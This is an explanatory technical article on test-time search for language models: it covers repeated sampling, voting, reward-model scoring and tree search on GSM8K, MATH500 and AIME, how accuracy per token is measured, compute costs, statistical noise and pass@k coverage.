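# Accuracy per token in test-time search: sampling, pruning and tree search on mathematics benchmarks

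## Background: tokens, traces and the three ways to spend more

Test-time search, also called test-time scaling, is a family of methods that use extra computation on a problem after a language model's training has finished. The model stays fixed, but a program may have it write a longer solution, draw forty separate solutions and return one, or build a solution piece by piece and drop the pieces that look bad. The computation grows roughly with the number of tokens generated, where a token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes (a short word or part of one). The practical question is therefore how many more correct answers a given number of extra tokens produces.

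### How a model writes a solution

A language model takes in a text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To write a solution, a program feeds in the problem, draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, feeds the longer text back in, and repeats until the draw produces a token that marks the end. The probabilities come from training on prediction: Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, write the objective as maximising the summed log-probability of each token that actually came next in the training text. For a problem x, the probability of a whole solution y with n tokens is the product

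P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Because the program draws tokens at random, it usually produces different solutions to the same problem on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary.

A trace is one complete written attempt at a problem. Each token in it becomes input for all the tokens after it, which can help or hurt. It helps when later lines build on written intermediate results. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 6 billion parameters on school word problems. It solved 20.6% of them when it wrote out its working, called a chain of thought, and 5.2% when it had to give the answer straight away.

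But a wrong line also stays in the text. If each step were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a two-step problem would succeed about 90% of the time and an eight-step problem about 66%. The models of 2021 had no way to correct themselves, and Cobbe and colleagues observed that once a solution went wrong, it quickly became unrecoverable.

An ordinary instruction-tuned model is further trained to imitate good responses to sample requests, and its solutions tend to be short. A reasoning model also undergoes reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, call the result "internal scaling" because nobody prescribes a length and the trained model itself determines when to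 stop. Its traces often run to many thousands of tokens and can include checks of earlier lines.

Several models have a switch that turns the long reasoning on or off, which makes the difference easy to see. Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard, from a company that benchmarks models, gives accuracy and tokens per question on a hard high-school contest:

| Model | Reasoning off | Tokens | Reasoning on | Tokens |
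|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.88% | 1,310 | 95.42% | 17,740 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.54% | 1,560 | 76.25% | 19,810 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.79% | 3,420 | 84.58% | 11,420 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025 preview) | 49.79% | 17,530 | 51.46% | 16,900 |

Claude Opus 4.5 gained under 19 points for more than 13 times the tokens. The Gemini row is unusual because the model still generated about 17,500 tokens per question with reasoning nominally off, and its score hardly differed between the two settings.

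### One tree, three ways to spend

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, describe all of these methods as operations on a tree. The problem statement is the root, each possible next token is a branch, each unfinished text is a point inside the tree, and each finished trace is a leaf. The whole tree is far too big to write out. Each trace uncovers one path through it, and generating more tokens uncovers more of the tree.

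In one school math problem, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six, including herself. Half of the people drink three sodas each, two people drink four each, and one drinks five. How many sodas remain? Tina bought 36 and the group drank 9 + 8 + 5 = 22, so 14 remain.

One way to spend more tokens is to lengthen a single trace. Suppose a model subtracts 9 and 8 from 36 and gets 19, leaving out the person who drank five. A short trace would end there. With more tokens, the model can check its working in the same trace, see that it has counted only five of the six people, and correct the answer to 14. If the check repeats the original misreading, the error stands, because there is no other trace to fall back on.

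One way to spend more tokens is to draw many complete traces independently and use a rule to reduce their answers to one. Suppose five traces end in 14, 19, 14, 20 and 14, where the 20 comes from reading the problem as if half the party had shared three sodas. Majority vote, also known as self-consistency, returns the most frequent answer, here 14. Best-of-N returns the trace that a scorer rates highest. Drawing complete traces never discards an unfinished solution, but it wastes tokens because all five traces compute 3 × 12 = 36, and the trace that went wrong in its second line still runs to its full length. The rule may also fail to pick a correct trace when there is one.

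*Searching over unfinished traces.* The program pauses after each step, such as a line or a paragraph. After "36 sodas" it has the model write two continuations, "three people drank three each, so 9" and "half the party drank 3". A scorer rates them 0.9 and 0.3. The program drops the 0.3 branch and uses the saved tokens to extend the other. This can take far fewer tokens per correct answer than drawing complete traces, provided the ratings are good. If they are bad, the program cuts off the branch that led to 14. Hariri and colleagues point out that no later computation can recover a correct leaf once every path to it has been cut.

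Many systems combine the three, most commonly by searching first and then voting over the finished traces. The names also vary. Zhang and colleagues use "sequential scaling" for building on earlier output, "parallel scaling" for generating many complete traces, and "hybrid scaling" for search.

### Scorers

A scorer is anything that rates a full or partial trace. It can be a separately trained model, the generating model's confidence in the tokens it wrote, or the judgement of a second language model. Its scores are estimates because it cannot use the benchmark's answer key, which is reserved for grading the final result.

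What should a scorer estimate? For a partial solution z, when the program will commit to one path, the ideal score is the one that Hariri and colleagues call the continuation value. For problems with right and wrong answers it comes to

Q(z) = the probability that a completion continued from z is correct.

One can approximate Q(z) by finishing the solution several times and counting successes, but this uses extra tokens and requires a way to tell which completions succeeded. A trained scorer uses fewer tokens. Cobbe and colleagues trained theirs by sampling 100 solutions to each training problem and labelling each one only by whether its final answer was correct. These labels count bad reasoning as good when it happens to reach the right answer.

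A process reward model (PRM) rates each step instead. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected 800,000 human labels, each marking one step of a model-written solution as positive, neutral or negative, and released them as PRM800K. The scorer trained on step labels beat scorers trained on final results, by about 8% according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). In a sample of 1,152 steps from the dataset's test questions, *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) counts 129 with errors, or 11.2%. Human labeling is expensive, and some newer work gets its labels from software. *LeanPRM* (2026) grounds its labels in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses a model trained on PRM800K as a baseline.

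A PRM's rating differs somewhat from Q(z), because a step can be correct without helping to solve the problem, and a flawless opening may come before the hard part. Hariri and colleagues call a check *sound* if it rejects a partial solution only when every completion of it is wrong. Pruning is safe only with a sound check, and learned scorers generally aren't sound.

### Where the methods came from

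Cobbe and colleagues presented their trained verifier in 2021, used it to pick the best of 100 solutions, and found a gain roughly equal to making the model 30 times larger. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that prompting alone could elicit a chain of thought, and another Google team, led by Xuezhi Wang, added self-consistency. *Tree of Thoughts*, by Shunyu Yao and colleagues, introduced search over partial solutions in 2023, the year PRM800K was released. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length. DeepSeek released R1, trained to do the same, with open weights in early 2025.

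### Why mathematics, and which problems

Nearly all of this work uses mathematics problems, mainly because a program can grade them by comparing the final answer, a number or a short expression, with a key. Essays and advice need human or model judges, whose verdicts shift with prompt wording and the order of presentation. Automatic grading is practical to repeat over hundreds of thousands of traces. However, like Cobbe and colleagues' labels, it gives full marks to a trace that reaches the right answer by guessing.

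Three benchmarks recur throughout the literature.

GSM8K consists of 8,500 school word problems by human writers, about 1,000 of them reserved for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and has a number as its answer. Cobbe and colleagues, who built it, think a bright middle-school student could solve every one. They also estimate that under 2% contain serious errors. The soda problem, one of the three examples they printed, has such an error. Its solution adds a stray 3 to the sodas drunk and ends with 11. A trace that correctly ends in 14 is therefore marked wrong, and errors like this would make a perfect score on GSM8K slightly suspicious.

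MATH500 is a set of 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues held out from MATH, a larger collection of competition problems in subjects such as algebra, geometry and probability. Answers are numbers or expressions, so a grading program must recognize correct answers written in different forms. Vals AI's *MATH 500*, which uses its own sample of 500 from the same collection, shows a model's attempt at 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°. In the trace, the model gets the clever step right, rewriting the sum as 3 plus three squared cotangents. It estimates the squared cotangents at 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031 but gives their total as 8 instead of 9, so its final answer is 11 instead of 12.

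The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is the hardest of the three. High-school students who did well in an earlier contest have three hours to answer 15 questions. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The median entrant gets between four and six right. There are two versions a year, so "AIME 2025" usually means 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points.

The strongest models have nearly saturated GSM8K, MATH and AIME. In September 2025 Vals AI described MGSM, which consists of GSM8K problems translated into other languages, as saturated. It has since stopped running MATH 500, where the top score was 96.40%, and AIME, where it was 98.13%. On AIME 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports 97% for GPT-5.5, while *TCSAlgBench* (2026), citing results that the same MathArena project had published by 18 September, reports 100% for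 both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The gap between 97% and 100% is about one problem. MathArena has replaced AIME with questions from recent research papers, on which GPT-6.1 Sol averages 80.6%.

Another problem with older AIME papers is that their questions and answers are on the internet. *MathArena* (2025) found signs that most leading models had been trained on AIME 2024.

Search studies mostly use open models of modest size, because a model that solves every problem on the first attempt, or never solves any, cannot be used to measure whether forty attempts help. Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 44.40% on Vals AI's 500 MATH problems, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Dekoninck and colleagues see the retired contests as useful mainly for smaller models and for measuring the effect of new methods.

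Frontier models have room to improve on harder tasks, such as writing formal proofs of new theorems, where the best score in *Beyond Benchmarks* is 47.2%. But agent systems for such work can cost over $50 per problem, too much to repeat the runs as often as a careful comparison needs. Open weights also let researchers stop a trace at any token, branch from it and record the probabilities along the way. Hariri and colleagues drew 80 traces for each of 120 contest questions from each of 20 open model configurations, 192,000 traces in all. The median configuration was right 56.49% of the time on a single attempt.

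## How accuracy per token is measured

A program uses the fewest tokens when it has a model make a single attempt at a problem. It may be allowed to use more, up to a fixed total per problem called its token budget, and accuracy changes with that budget. A plot of accuracy against tokens used is the method's accuracy-token curve. Hariri and colleagues write it as G(B), the expected accuracy of the answer that a whole procedure returns under budget B, and note that the curve is not guaranteed to rise. People use "accuracy per token" for at least three measures taken from this curve, which can rank the same methods differently.

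### Three readings of one curve

Take an invented model that writes 1,000 tokens per trace. A program draws 1, 8 or 32 traces and returns the majority answer.

| Traces | Tokens per problem | Accuracy | Correct answers per 1,000 tokens | Points gained per extra 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.500 | – |
| 8 | 8,000 | 64% | 0.080 | 2.00 |
| 32 | 32,000 | 70% | 0.022 | 0.25 |

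The fourth column is the plain ratio. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define it as

E₀ = 1000 × (correct answers) / (generated tokens)

with both quantities summed over the whole benchmark. They sum before dividing because an average of each problem's own ratio would give too much weight to short, lucky successes.

By this measure, one trace scores more than twenty times higher than 32 traces, even though it solves 20 fewer problems in every hundred. Accuracy can at most double from 50%, so even a method that solved every problem would have a lower ratio than the single trace once it used more than 2,000 tokens. For independent traces, the ratio is always highest, or tied for highest, at one trace, whatever the single-trace accuracy. If a trace solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k traces solves it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is never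 more than kp. Voting can't beat this chance, because it can't return a correct answer that none of the traces contains. Accuracy therefore grows at most k-fold while tokens grow k-fold. Search over partial solutions can exceed this bound, but mostly where single-trace accuracy is very low. For example, going from 2% to 10% for four times the tokens raises the ratio.

The same thing happens with real models. On CogniLoad, a set of logic puzzles in which a model tracks facts about several people through a series of updates, Kaiser and colleagues found that GPT-5 was right 92% of the time with 6,897 tokens per puzzle and o3 was right 89% of the time with 5,869, so GPT-5 is more accurate but has the lower ratio. The contrast is starker on the Go problems in *TsuGO*, where Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models four candidate moves per position and computed a version of the ratio that runs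 from 0 to 100. On the hard positions, GLM-4.6V chose correctly 28.8% of the time with about 2,600 tokens and scored 91.7, while Kimi-K2.5 chose correctly 34.0% of the time with about 21,300 tokens and scored 61.5. A program that guessed at random and wrote nothing would be right 25% of the time and score 100.

The ratio is still useful for diagnosis. Kaiser and colleagues split it into three parts, multiplying the share of attempts that finish within the token limit by the share of finished attempts that are correct, then dividing by mean length. On CogniLoad, Gemini 2.5 Pro had less than half o4-mini's ratio at almost the same accuracy. Gemini was usually correct when it finished, but it often ran out of tokens before finishing.

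The last column is the slope of the curve, the accuracy gained from the next thousand tokens. Anyone deciding whether to use more tokens needs this number, which falls eightfold between the second and third rows. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) use a related measure, dividing the gain in percentage points by the factor by which tokens grew. A gain of five points for five times the tokens scores 1, which they treat as break-even, though they acknowledge that this threshold is a convention. When they moved GPT-5.5 from its "high" to its "xhigh" reasoning setting on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, accuracy rose by 0.3 points, for a score of 0.175.

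The score divides the points gained by the token count as a multiple of the baseline's, so a longer baseline raises the score. In the AIME table in the previous section, the score for switching on reasoning is 5.9 for DeepSeek V3.2 (about 20 points for 3.3 times the tokens) and 1.4 for Claude Opus 4.5, a fourfold difference. In points per extra thousand tokens, the difference is only about twofold, 2.5 against 1.1, because DeepSeek V3.2 was already writing 3,420 tokens with reasoning off.

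The remaining way to read the plot is to ask how many tokens a method needs to reach a target accuracy. Linear interpolation between the rows of the invented table gives about 6,000 tokens for 60% and about 24,000 for 68%. No budget in the table reaches 75%. The ratio between the token counts of two methods depends heavily on the target. *LATTS* (Uscidda, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each step, with a new method that redraws each step until a scorer accepts it. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH500, the new method needed about a tenth as many tokens to get half the problems right, and about a fiftieth as many to match beam search's best accuracy. Both figures come from the same pair of curves, but where a curve is nearly flat, a small difference in accuracy corresponds to a large difference in tokens.

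The whole curve gives all three readings, but no single reading is enough to reconstruct it. One method beats another outright only if its curve is at least as high at every budget, which is the standard Uscidda and colleagues set. If the curves cross, the better method depends on the budget.

### What to put on the horizontal axis

"Tokens" itself has several meanings, and authors count other resources too.

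| Count | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Traces | Their length, which varies more than tenfold between models |
| Tokens in the returned trace | Every trace and branch the program threw away |
| All generated tokens | The scorer's work and all re-reading of text |
| Tokens read and written | The much shorter time it takes to read a token than to write one |
| Floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) | Time spent moving data in and out of memory |
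| Peak memory | How long the program occupies it |
| Waiting time | How much hardware was working in parallel |
| Price | Everything except one provider's rates on one date |

Most search papers count all generated tokens. Uscidda and colleagues include rejected steps in their total. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki, 2026) gives each problem 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 output tokens for the entire search. Neither paper counts the scorer, which Uscidda and colleagues say they omit for simplicity.

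The horizontal axis shows only generation, which is a large omission here because the scorer had 7 billion parameters and the generator 1 billion. Operations per token grow roughly in line with parameters, so if the scorer reads each proposed step once, it performs something like seven times as many operations as the generator. Counting the scorer's operations would probably leave LATTS ahead of beam search, because LATTS made about 20 scorer calls per problem and beam search about 80. LATTS's lead over plain majority voting would shrink, because voting calls no scorer.

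The computation spent re-reading text is easier to overlook. Wani and colleagues exclude input tokens because, they argue, the benchmark's prompt determines them. This is reasonable when a model reads a question once and answers it, but a search program may send the same partial solution back to the model dozens of times, so the input also depends on the method. A server can avoid most of this repeated work with a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for text already processed but uses additional memory.

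Averages can also hide unusually long runs and runs cut off by a token cap. Wani and colleagues excluded one pair of runs from their totals because a Grok model had produced 870,000 tokens with reasoning off, probably because it failed to stop, compared with 48,000 with reasoning on. When Hariri and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at high effort on 186 contest problems, 16% of its traces hit the cap of 81,920 tokens, so the accuracy at that setting depends partly on the cap they chose.

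Hariri and colleagues propose that a budget should cover four things, in whatever unit the experimenter declares:

total cost = generation + scoring + control + decision

Control means deciding when to stop or where to search next, and decision means choosing the final answer. The total should include discarded tokens and warm-up runs. Waiting time and peak memory can't be added up this way, so they should be reported separately.

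### The cost of reading and the cost of writing

A scorer that returns a number mostly reads, and a generator mostly writes. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, give approximate operation counts for both. Let the model have L layers, a hidden size d (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token), an intermediate size m inside each layer, and a vocabulary of V possible tokens. To read T_in tokens and then write T_out tokens takes about

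operations = L × [(8d² + 4dm)(T_in + T_out) + 4d × A] + 2dV × T_out

A = T_in(T_in + 1)/2 + T_in × T_out + T_out(T_out − 1)/2

The term with 8d² + 4dm is the fixed amount of computation per token in each layer. A counts pairs of tokens, because each token attends to the ones before it. Its three parts count input tokens attending to input, output tokens attending to input, and output tokens attending to output. The last term in the main formula, 2dV, is the computation needed to turn the model's internal state into a probability for every word in the vocabulary, which is done only for output tokens.

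With round numbers close to those of an 8-billion-parameter model (d = 4,000, m = 14,000, L = 32, V = 128,000), the fixed work is 11.3 billion operations per token. At position 2,000, attention to earlier tokens adds 1.0 billion, and writing a token adds another 1.0 billion to score the vocabulary. So reading a token takes about 92% as many operations as writing one.

Reading a token takes much less time than writing one, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text together but has to write them one at a time. Montgomery and colleagues scored 32 traces from a 32-billion-parameter model with a small scorer that read each final write-up and returned one number. Scoring took 2.0% of the operations used for generation and 0.1% of the time, 1.66 seconds against 1,434. A verifier that writes a critique before its verdict also has to write one token at a time, and one pass of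 it over the same 32 traces took over 50% more operations than generating them.

The computation for attention grows with the square of a trace's length, so methods that generate the same number of tokens can use different numbers of operations. With an 8-billion-parameter model, one trace of 16,000 tokens takes about 30% more operations than sixteen traces of 1,000 tokens.

Price follows yet another rule. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, write the cost of a call to a commercial model as

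c = α₁ × n_I + α₂ × n_O

where n_I and n_O are the input and output tokens and α₁ and α₂ are the provider's rates for each. When a program asks for many samples of one prompt, it pays for the prompt once. On one's own machines, the price of a token is the running cost per second divided by the tokens produced per second. Wani and colleagues put an eight-GPU server at $0.00633 a second. That is $6.33 per million tokens at 1,000 tokens a second and $0.63 at 10,000, provided the server stays busy.

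### Equal in what?

A matched comparison gives the competing methods equal amounts of some named resource. The choice of resource can decide which method wins, and timings from Montgomery and colleagues show how large the effect is. For example, if one method draws 8 traces and has a verifier write two critiques of each, the number of traces that plain majority voting should get depends on which resource is matched.

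The critique method draws 8 traces and checks each one twice. Voting gets 8 traces when the comparison matches the number of traces, and about 24 when it matches generated tokens, if a critique is as long as a solution. It gets about 33 when the comparison matches operations, because the critiques in this experiment took more operations than the solutions did. It gets 32 when the comparison matches time on one graphics processor, since drawing 32 traces took 1,434 seconds and drawing 8 and checking each twice took 1,441. In the invented table, voting reached 64% with 8 traces and 70% with 32. If the critiques raised accuracy with 8 traces to 67%, the critique method would beat voting by three points when the comparison matches traces and lose by three when it matches operations or time.

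Montgomery and colleagues' results depend on the budget. On AIME 2025 they compared written critiques with a low-compute hybrid that combines voting with the small scorer. The hybrid scored 15.3 points higher at 13.8 minutes per problem and 2.8 points higher at 15.7 minutes. It stayed ahead for every budget under 22.5 minutes, or under 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. With much larger budgets, extra traces added little and the critiques scored higher.

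Matching methods by time also favours those that run in parallel. One trace took 273 seconds and four took 288, although the four used four times as many tokens. A search that must wait for a scorer after every step benefits less. It can draw its candidate steps in a batch, but Uscidda and colleagues note that this shortens the wait by generating extra tokens.

Wang and colleagues observed that papers proposing new prompting strategies rarely compared them with baselines on the same budget. They reran several of these strategies, mainly on GPT-3.5, with limits of 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. A debate among six copies of a model uses 18 queries over three rounds. Reflexion, in which a model criticises its failed attempt and tries again, uses 19 queries for ten attempts and nine reflections. Self-consistency with 20 samples matched or beat both on all five datasets, which included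 GSM8K and MATH. The gap was wider when measured in tokens than in queries, because each debater has to read what the others wrote in earlier rounds.

The exception was *Tree of Thoughts* on the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. With GPT-4, it beat the simpler methods by a wide margin even at equal budgets, because their accuracy levelled off early. With GPT-3.5, it lost to self-consistency. Matching budgets therefore does not always favour the simpler method, and a finding from one model may not hold for a stronger one.

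### The best trace in the pool and the answer that comes back

Some papers plot pass@k, also called coverage, which is the chance that at least one of k traces is correct. It equals the accuracy of a system that always picks a correct trace when there is one. If the traces are independent, pass@k is the average over problems of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that a single trace solves the problem. Adding traces never lowers pass@k, but it can lower the accuracy of the answers a real system returns.

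Hariri and colleagues measured coverage and the accuracy of the returned answer on the same traces. Their strongest model on single attempts, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, was right 75.56% of the time with one trace. With 80 traces, coverage was 91.67% and majority vote was right 78.33% of the time. Returning the trace with the highest average token probability instead lowered accuracy to 65.83%, about ten points below a single attempt. A plot of coverage alone would show a gain of about 16 points for that system, even though its answers had become less accurate.

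On the newer set of 186 contest problems, a judge that never saw the reference answers scored 8 to 16 points below coverage at 80 traces, depending on the model and effort setting. Coverage is an upper limit on the accuracy of any selection rule applied to the same pool of traces. A system can reach that limit only if it includes a near-perfect checker, such as a program that verifies formal proofs.

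In what Hariri and colleagues call a shared-bank comparison, every selection rule receives the same stored traces, so a difference in accuracy must come from the rules. This takes little compute and is precise, but it cannot measure the tokens a method would save by stopping early, because the traces have already been generated. Claims about accuracy per token need an end-to-end comparison, in which each method generates its own traces, runs its own scorer and applies its own stopping rule. The finished traces from a tree search share beginnings, so they are not independent draws. Pass@k therefore describes the pool that the search returned and does not predict what a larger pool would contain.

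### How much of a difference is noise

If a method solves a fraction p of n problems, the standard error of that accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy the method would have on an unlimited number of similar problems. At p = 0.5 and n = 30 it is √(0.25/30) = 0.091, or about 9 points.

| Benchmark | Problems | Worth of one problem | Standard error at 50% accuracy |
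|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 3.3 points | 9.1 points |
| AIME, two years | 60 | 1.7 points | 6.5 points |
| MATH500 | 500 | 0.2 points | 2.2 points |
| GSM8K test set | 1,319 | 0.08 points | 1.4 points |

A score of 50% on one year's AIME is thus compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 32% to 68%. The error arises because the traces are random and because the 30 problems are a small sample of those that could have been asked. Repeating the run reduces only the error from random traces. If a model always solved 15 of the problems and never solved the others, a hundred repeats would all give 50%, but that score would still be a poor guide to next year's contest.

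*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) gives an idea of how much measured accuracy varies by chance. It reports 16 evaluations of one fixed model on AIME 2024, each with eight traces per problem. Average single-trace accuracy was 27.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points between evaluations. Average pass@8 was 56.5%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Pass@8 varies more because it reduces eight traces to one yes or no per problem.

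Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each and reported a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between runs. The upper end looks too high, since independent attempts at 30 problems cannot have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, and 15 may be closer to the gap between the best and worst runs. Even 5 points is more than most claimed improvements. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs, but most comparisons on AIME 2025 used only one, according to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025).

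Error bars can also leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems. Montgomery and colleagues report 66.6 ± 0.5 for majority voting on AIME 2025 and 69.1 ± 0.5 for their best hybrid. They obtained the ± by repeatedly drawing subsets of 32 traces from a stored set of 128 per problem, so it covers only the variation in which traces were drawn. The 2.5-point difference amounts to less than one problem. It is probably real for these 30 problems but may not hold on another 30.

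Paired tests can detect smaller differences between methods run on the same problems. Two methods usually fail on mostly the same problems, so the informative ones are those that only one method solves. Suppose A solves 300 of the 500 problems in MATH500 and B solves 315. If the results are treated as independent samples, the 3-point difference has a standard error of about 3.1 points and could easily be due to chance. But suppose B solved 25 problems that A missed, and A solved 10 that B missed. If the methods were equally good, each of those 35 problems would be equally likely to have been solved by either one, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would occur less than 2% of the time.

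Even with pairing, a very small benchmark can detect only large differences. With one run per method on 30 problems, the smallest lead that can reach the usual 5% threshold is six problems, or 20 percentage points, and only if the other method solves no problem that the leader misses. With several runs per method, it is better to average each method's successes on each problem and compare the averages problem by problem.

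Hardware also adds noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and saw AIME 2024 scores differ by up to 8 points. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports that repeated runs with identical prompts gave slightly different scores even when the model always took its most probable token. It also separates evaluation seeds, which change the sampled traces, from training seeds, which produce a different model. Resampling one model typically moved its score by 0.6 points on the larger benchmarks, while three models from the same training recipe scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH500. Test-time search does not retrain the generator, but many methods train a scorer, so a claim about how to train scorers needs evidence from more than one trained scorer.

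Contamination is a separate problem, and more runs cannot reveal it. Some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory, according to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), but fail on contests published after their training. Comparing two search methods on the same model partly controls for this, because both benefit from what the model remembers. Contamination still changes the shape of the accuracy curve. The model solves memorised problems on the first trace, so extra traces appear to improve accuracy less than they would on fresh problems. The usual check is to repeat the experiment on a newer contest. When Hochlehnert and colleagues did this, the accuracy of models trained by reinforcement learning dropped markedly from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025.

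### A checklist for reading a result

- Is there a curve, or a single point? A multiplier such as "ten times fewer tokens" needs its target accuracy beside it.
- Does the token count include discarded branches, the scorer and re-read text? If not, look for the size of the scorer and the number of times the program called it.
- Did a simple baseline, usually majority voting, get the same number of tokens and the same care in tuning? Hochlehnert and colleagues saw accuracy move by up to 15 points with temperature alone. The tuning should use problems outside the test set.
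- How much of the budget did each method actually spend? Miyamoto and colleagues warn that a search can stop early and leave tokens unused. In their own experiments a single trace has the same accuracy under the 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 headings, because it ends long before the limit. A search can also overshoot, since their program checks the total only between expansions.
- Is the accuracy that of the returned answer, or coverage?
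- How many problems separate the two methods, over how many runs, and did the authors pair them? For Llama 3.1 8B on 60 AIME problems, Miyamoto and colleagues report 8.9% for Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of partial solutions, and 5.6% for repeated sampling. Over three runs that is 16 successes against 10 in 180 attempts.
- Does the result hold on a contest newer than the model, and on a second model family? *One Symptom, Three Levers* lists effects that appear with Qwen models and vanish with Llama and OLMo.

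## Drawing many independent traces, and the effect of temperature

When a program draws complete traces independently, the chance that at least one is correct, called coverage, depends only on the number of traces and how often a single trace succeeds. This is therefore the only method whose accuracy-token curve can be derived on paper, with accuracy measured as coverage.

### Coverage for one problem, then for a benchmark

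The previous section used the formula for coverage without deriving it. If one trace solves a problem with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent traces all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

coverage = pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each trace has probability p = 0.05 of being correct, the probability that at least one of ten independent traces is correct is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.401. This is less than 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 because some sets of ten contain more than one correct trace, and the extra correct traces add nothing.

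To see what averaging over a benchmark does, take three problems with p = 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005.

| Problem | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| p = 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.401 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| p = 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 | 0.993 |
| Mean | 0.185 | 0.483 | 0.796 | 0.998 |

Putting the average p into the formula gives too high a figure, because averaging hides how low p is on the hard problems. The average here is 0.185, which would give 0.87 at ten traces, while the true figure is 0.48.

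The mean rises by about 0.3 from one trace to ten, and again from ten to a hundred. The second step takes ten times as many extra tokens as the first, so each extra trace raises the mean by about a tenth as much, though the two gains look equal on a plot with a logarithmic horizontal axis. They are equal only because the three problems are spaced a factor of ten apart, so each tenfold increase in traces makes the next one likely to be solved. After a hundred traces, only one problem is left to gain on, and the next tenfold increase adds only 0.2.

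Most of the tokens go to problems that are already solved. A program with a perfect checker could stop at the first correct trace. With a cap of 100 traces per problem, it would draw an average of 2 for the easy problem, 20 for the middle one and 79 for the hard one. This would give the same coverage with about 101 traces instead of 300.

*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) uses a problem's hardness, H = −1/ln(1 − p), to identify which problems benefit most from extra traces at a given budget. H is the number of traces needed for a 63% chance of success. For small p it is close to 1/p, and the three problems above have hardness 1.4, 19.5 and 199.5. At a budget of k traces, one more trace helps most on problems whose hardness equals k. The benefit falls to about a third of its maximum when k is 0.16 or 3.15 times the hardness. At any one budget, extra traces therefore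 mainly help problems within a roughly twentyfold range of hardness, because easier problems are probably already solved and harder ones are unlikely to be solved by one more trace.

To estimate coverage from real data, researchers store N traces per problem, count the C correct ones, and work out what fraction of all possible sets of k stored traces contains at least one of them:

estimated pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k from the N − C wrong traces) / (ways to choose k from all N)

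With ten stored traces, one of them correct, and k = 5, the estimated coverage is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. The formula is unbiased but only works for k up to N, the number of stored traces, so estimating coverage at 10,000 traces requires drawing at least that many or extrapolating.

### Why failure falls as a power of k

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 traces per problem. On 128 problems from MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 traces to 98.44% at 10,000, but selecting answers by voting or with a trained scorer improved accuracy by less than one point over the same range. Pythia-160M's coverage rose from 0.27% at one trace to 57% at 10,000. With the same number of floating-point operations, the 8-billion-parameter Llama covered more problems on GSM8K and MATH than the 70-billion-parameter version. On competitive programming,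 the larger model was nearly always more compute-efficient.

For most models and tasks, Brown and colleagues could fit the curve with

coverage ≈ exp(−a k⁻ᵇ)

where a and b are positive constants for each model and benchmark. When coverage is close to 1 this means that the failure rate is about a k⁻ᵇ, a power of k. With b = 0.3, ten times the traces cut the failure rate in half. With b = 1, they cut it to a tenth.

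For a single problem, the chance that all k traces fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that one trace is correct. This falls exponentially with k, far faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, tested Pythia models on the 128 MATH problems and found that each problem follows its own exponential. The slow decline appears only in the average across problems, and it comes from the problems with very small p.

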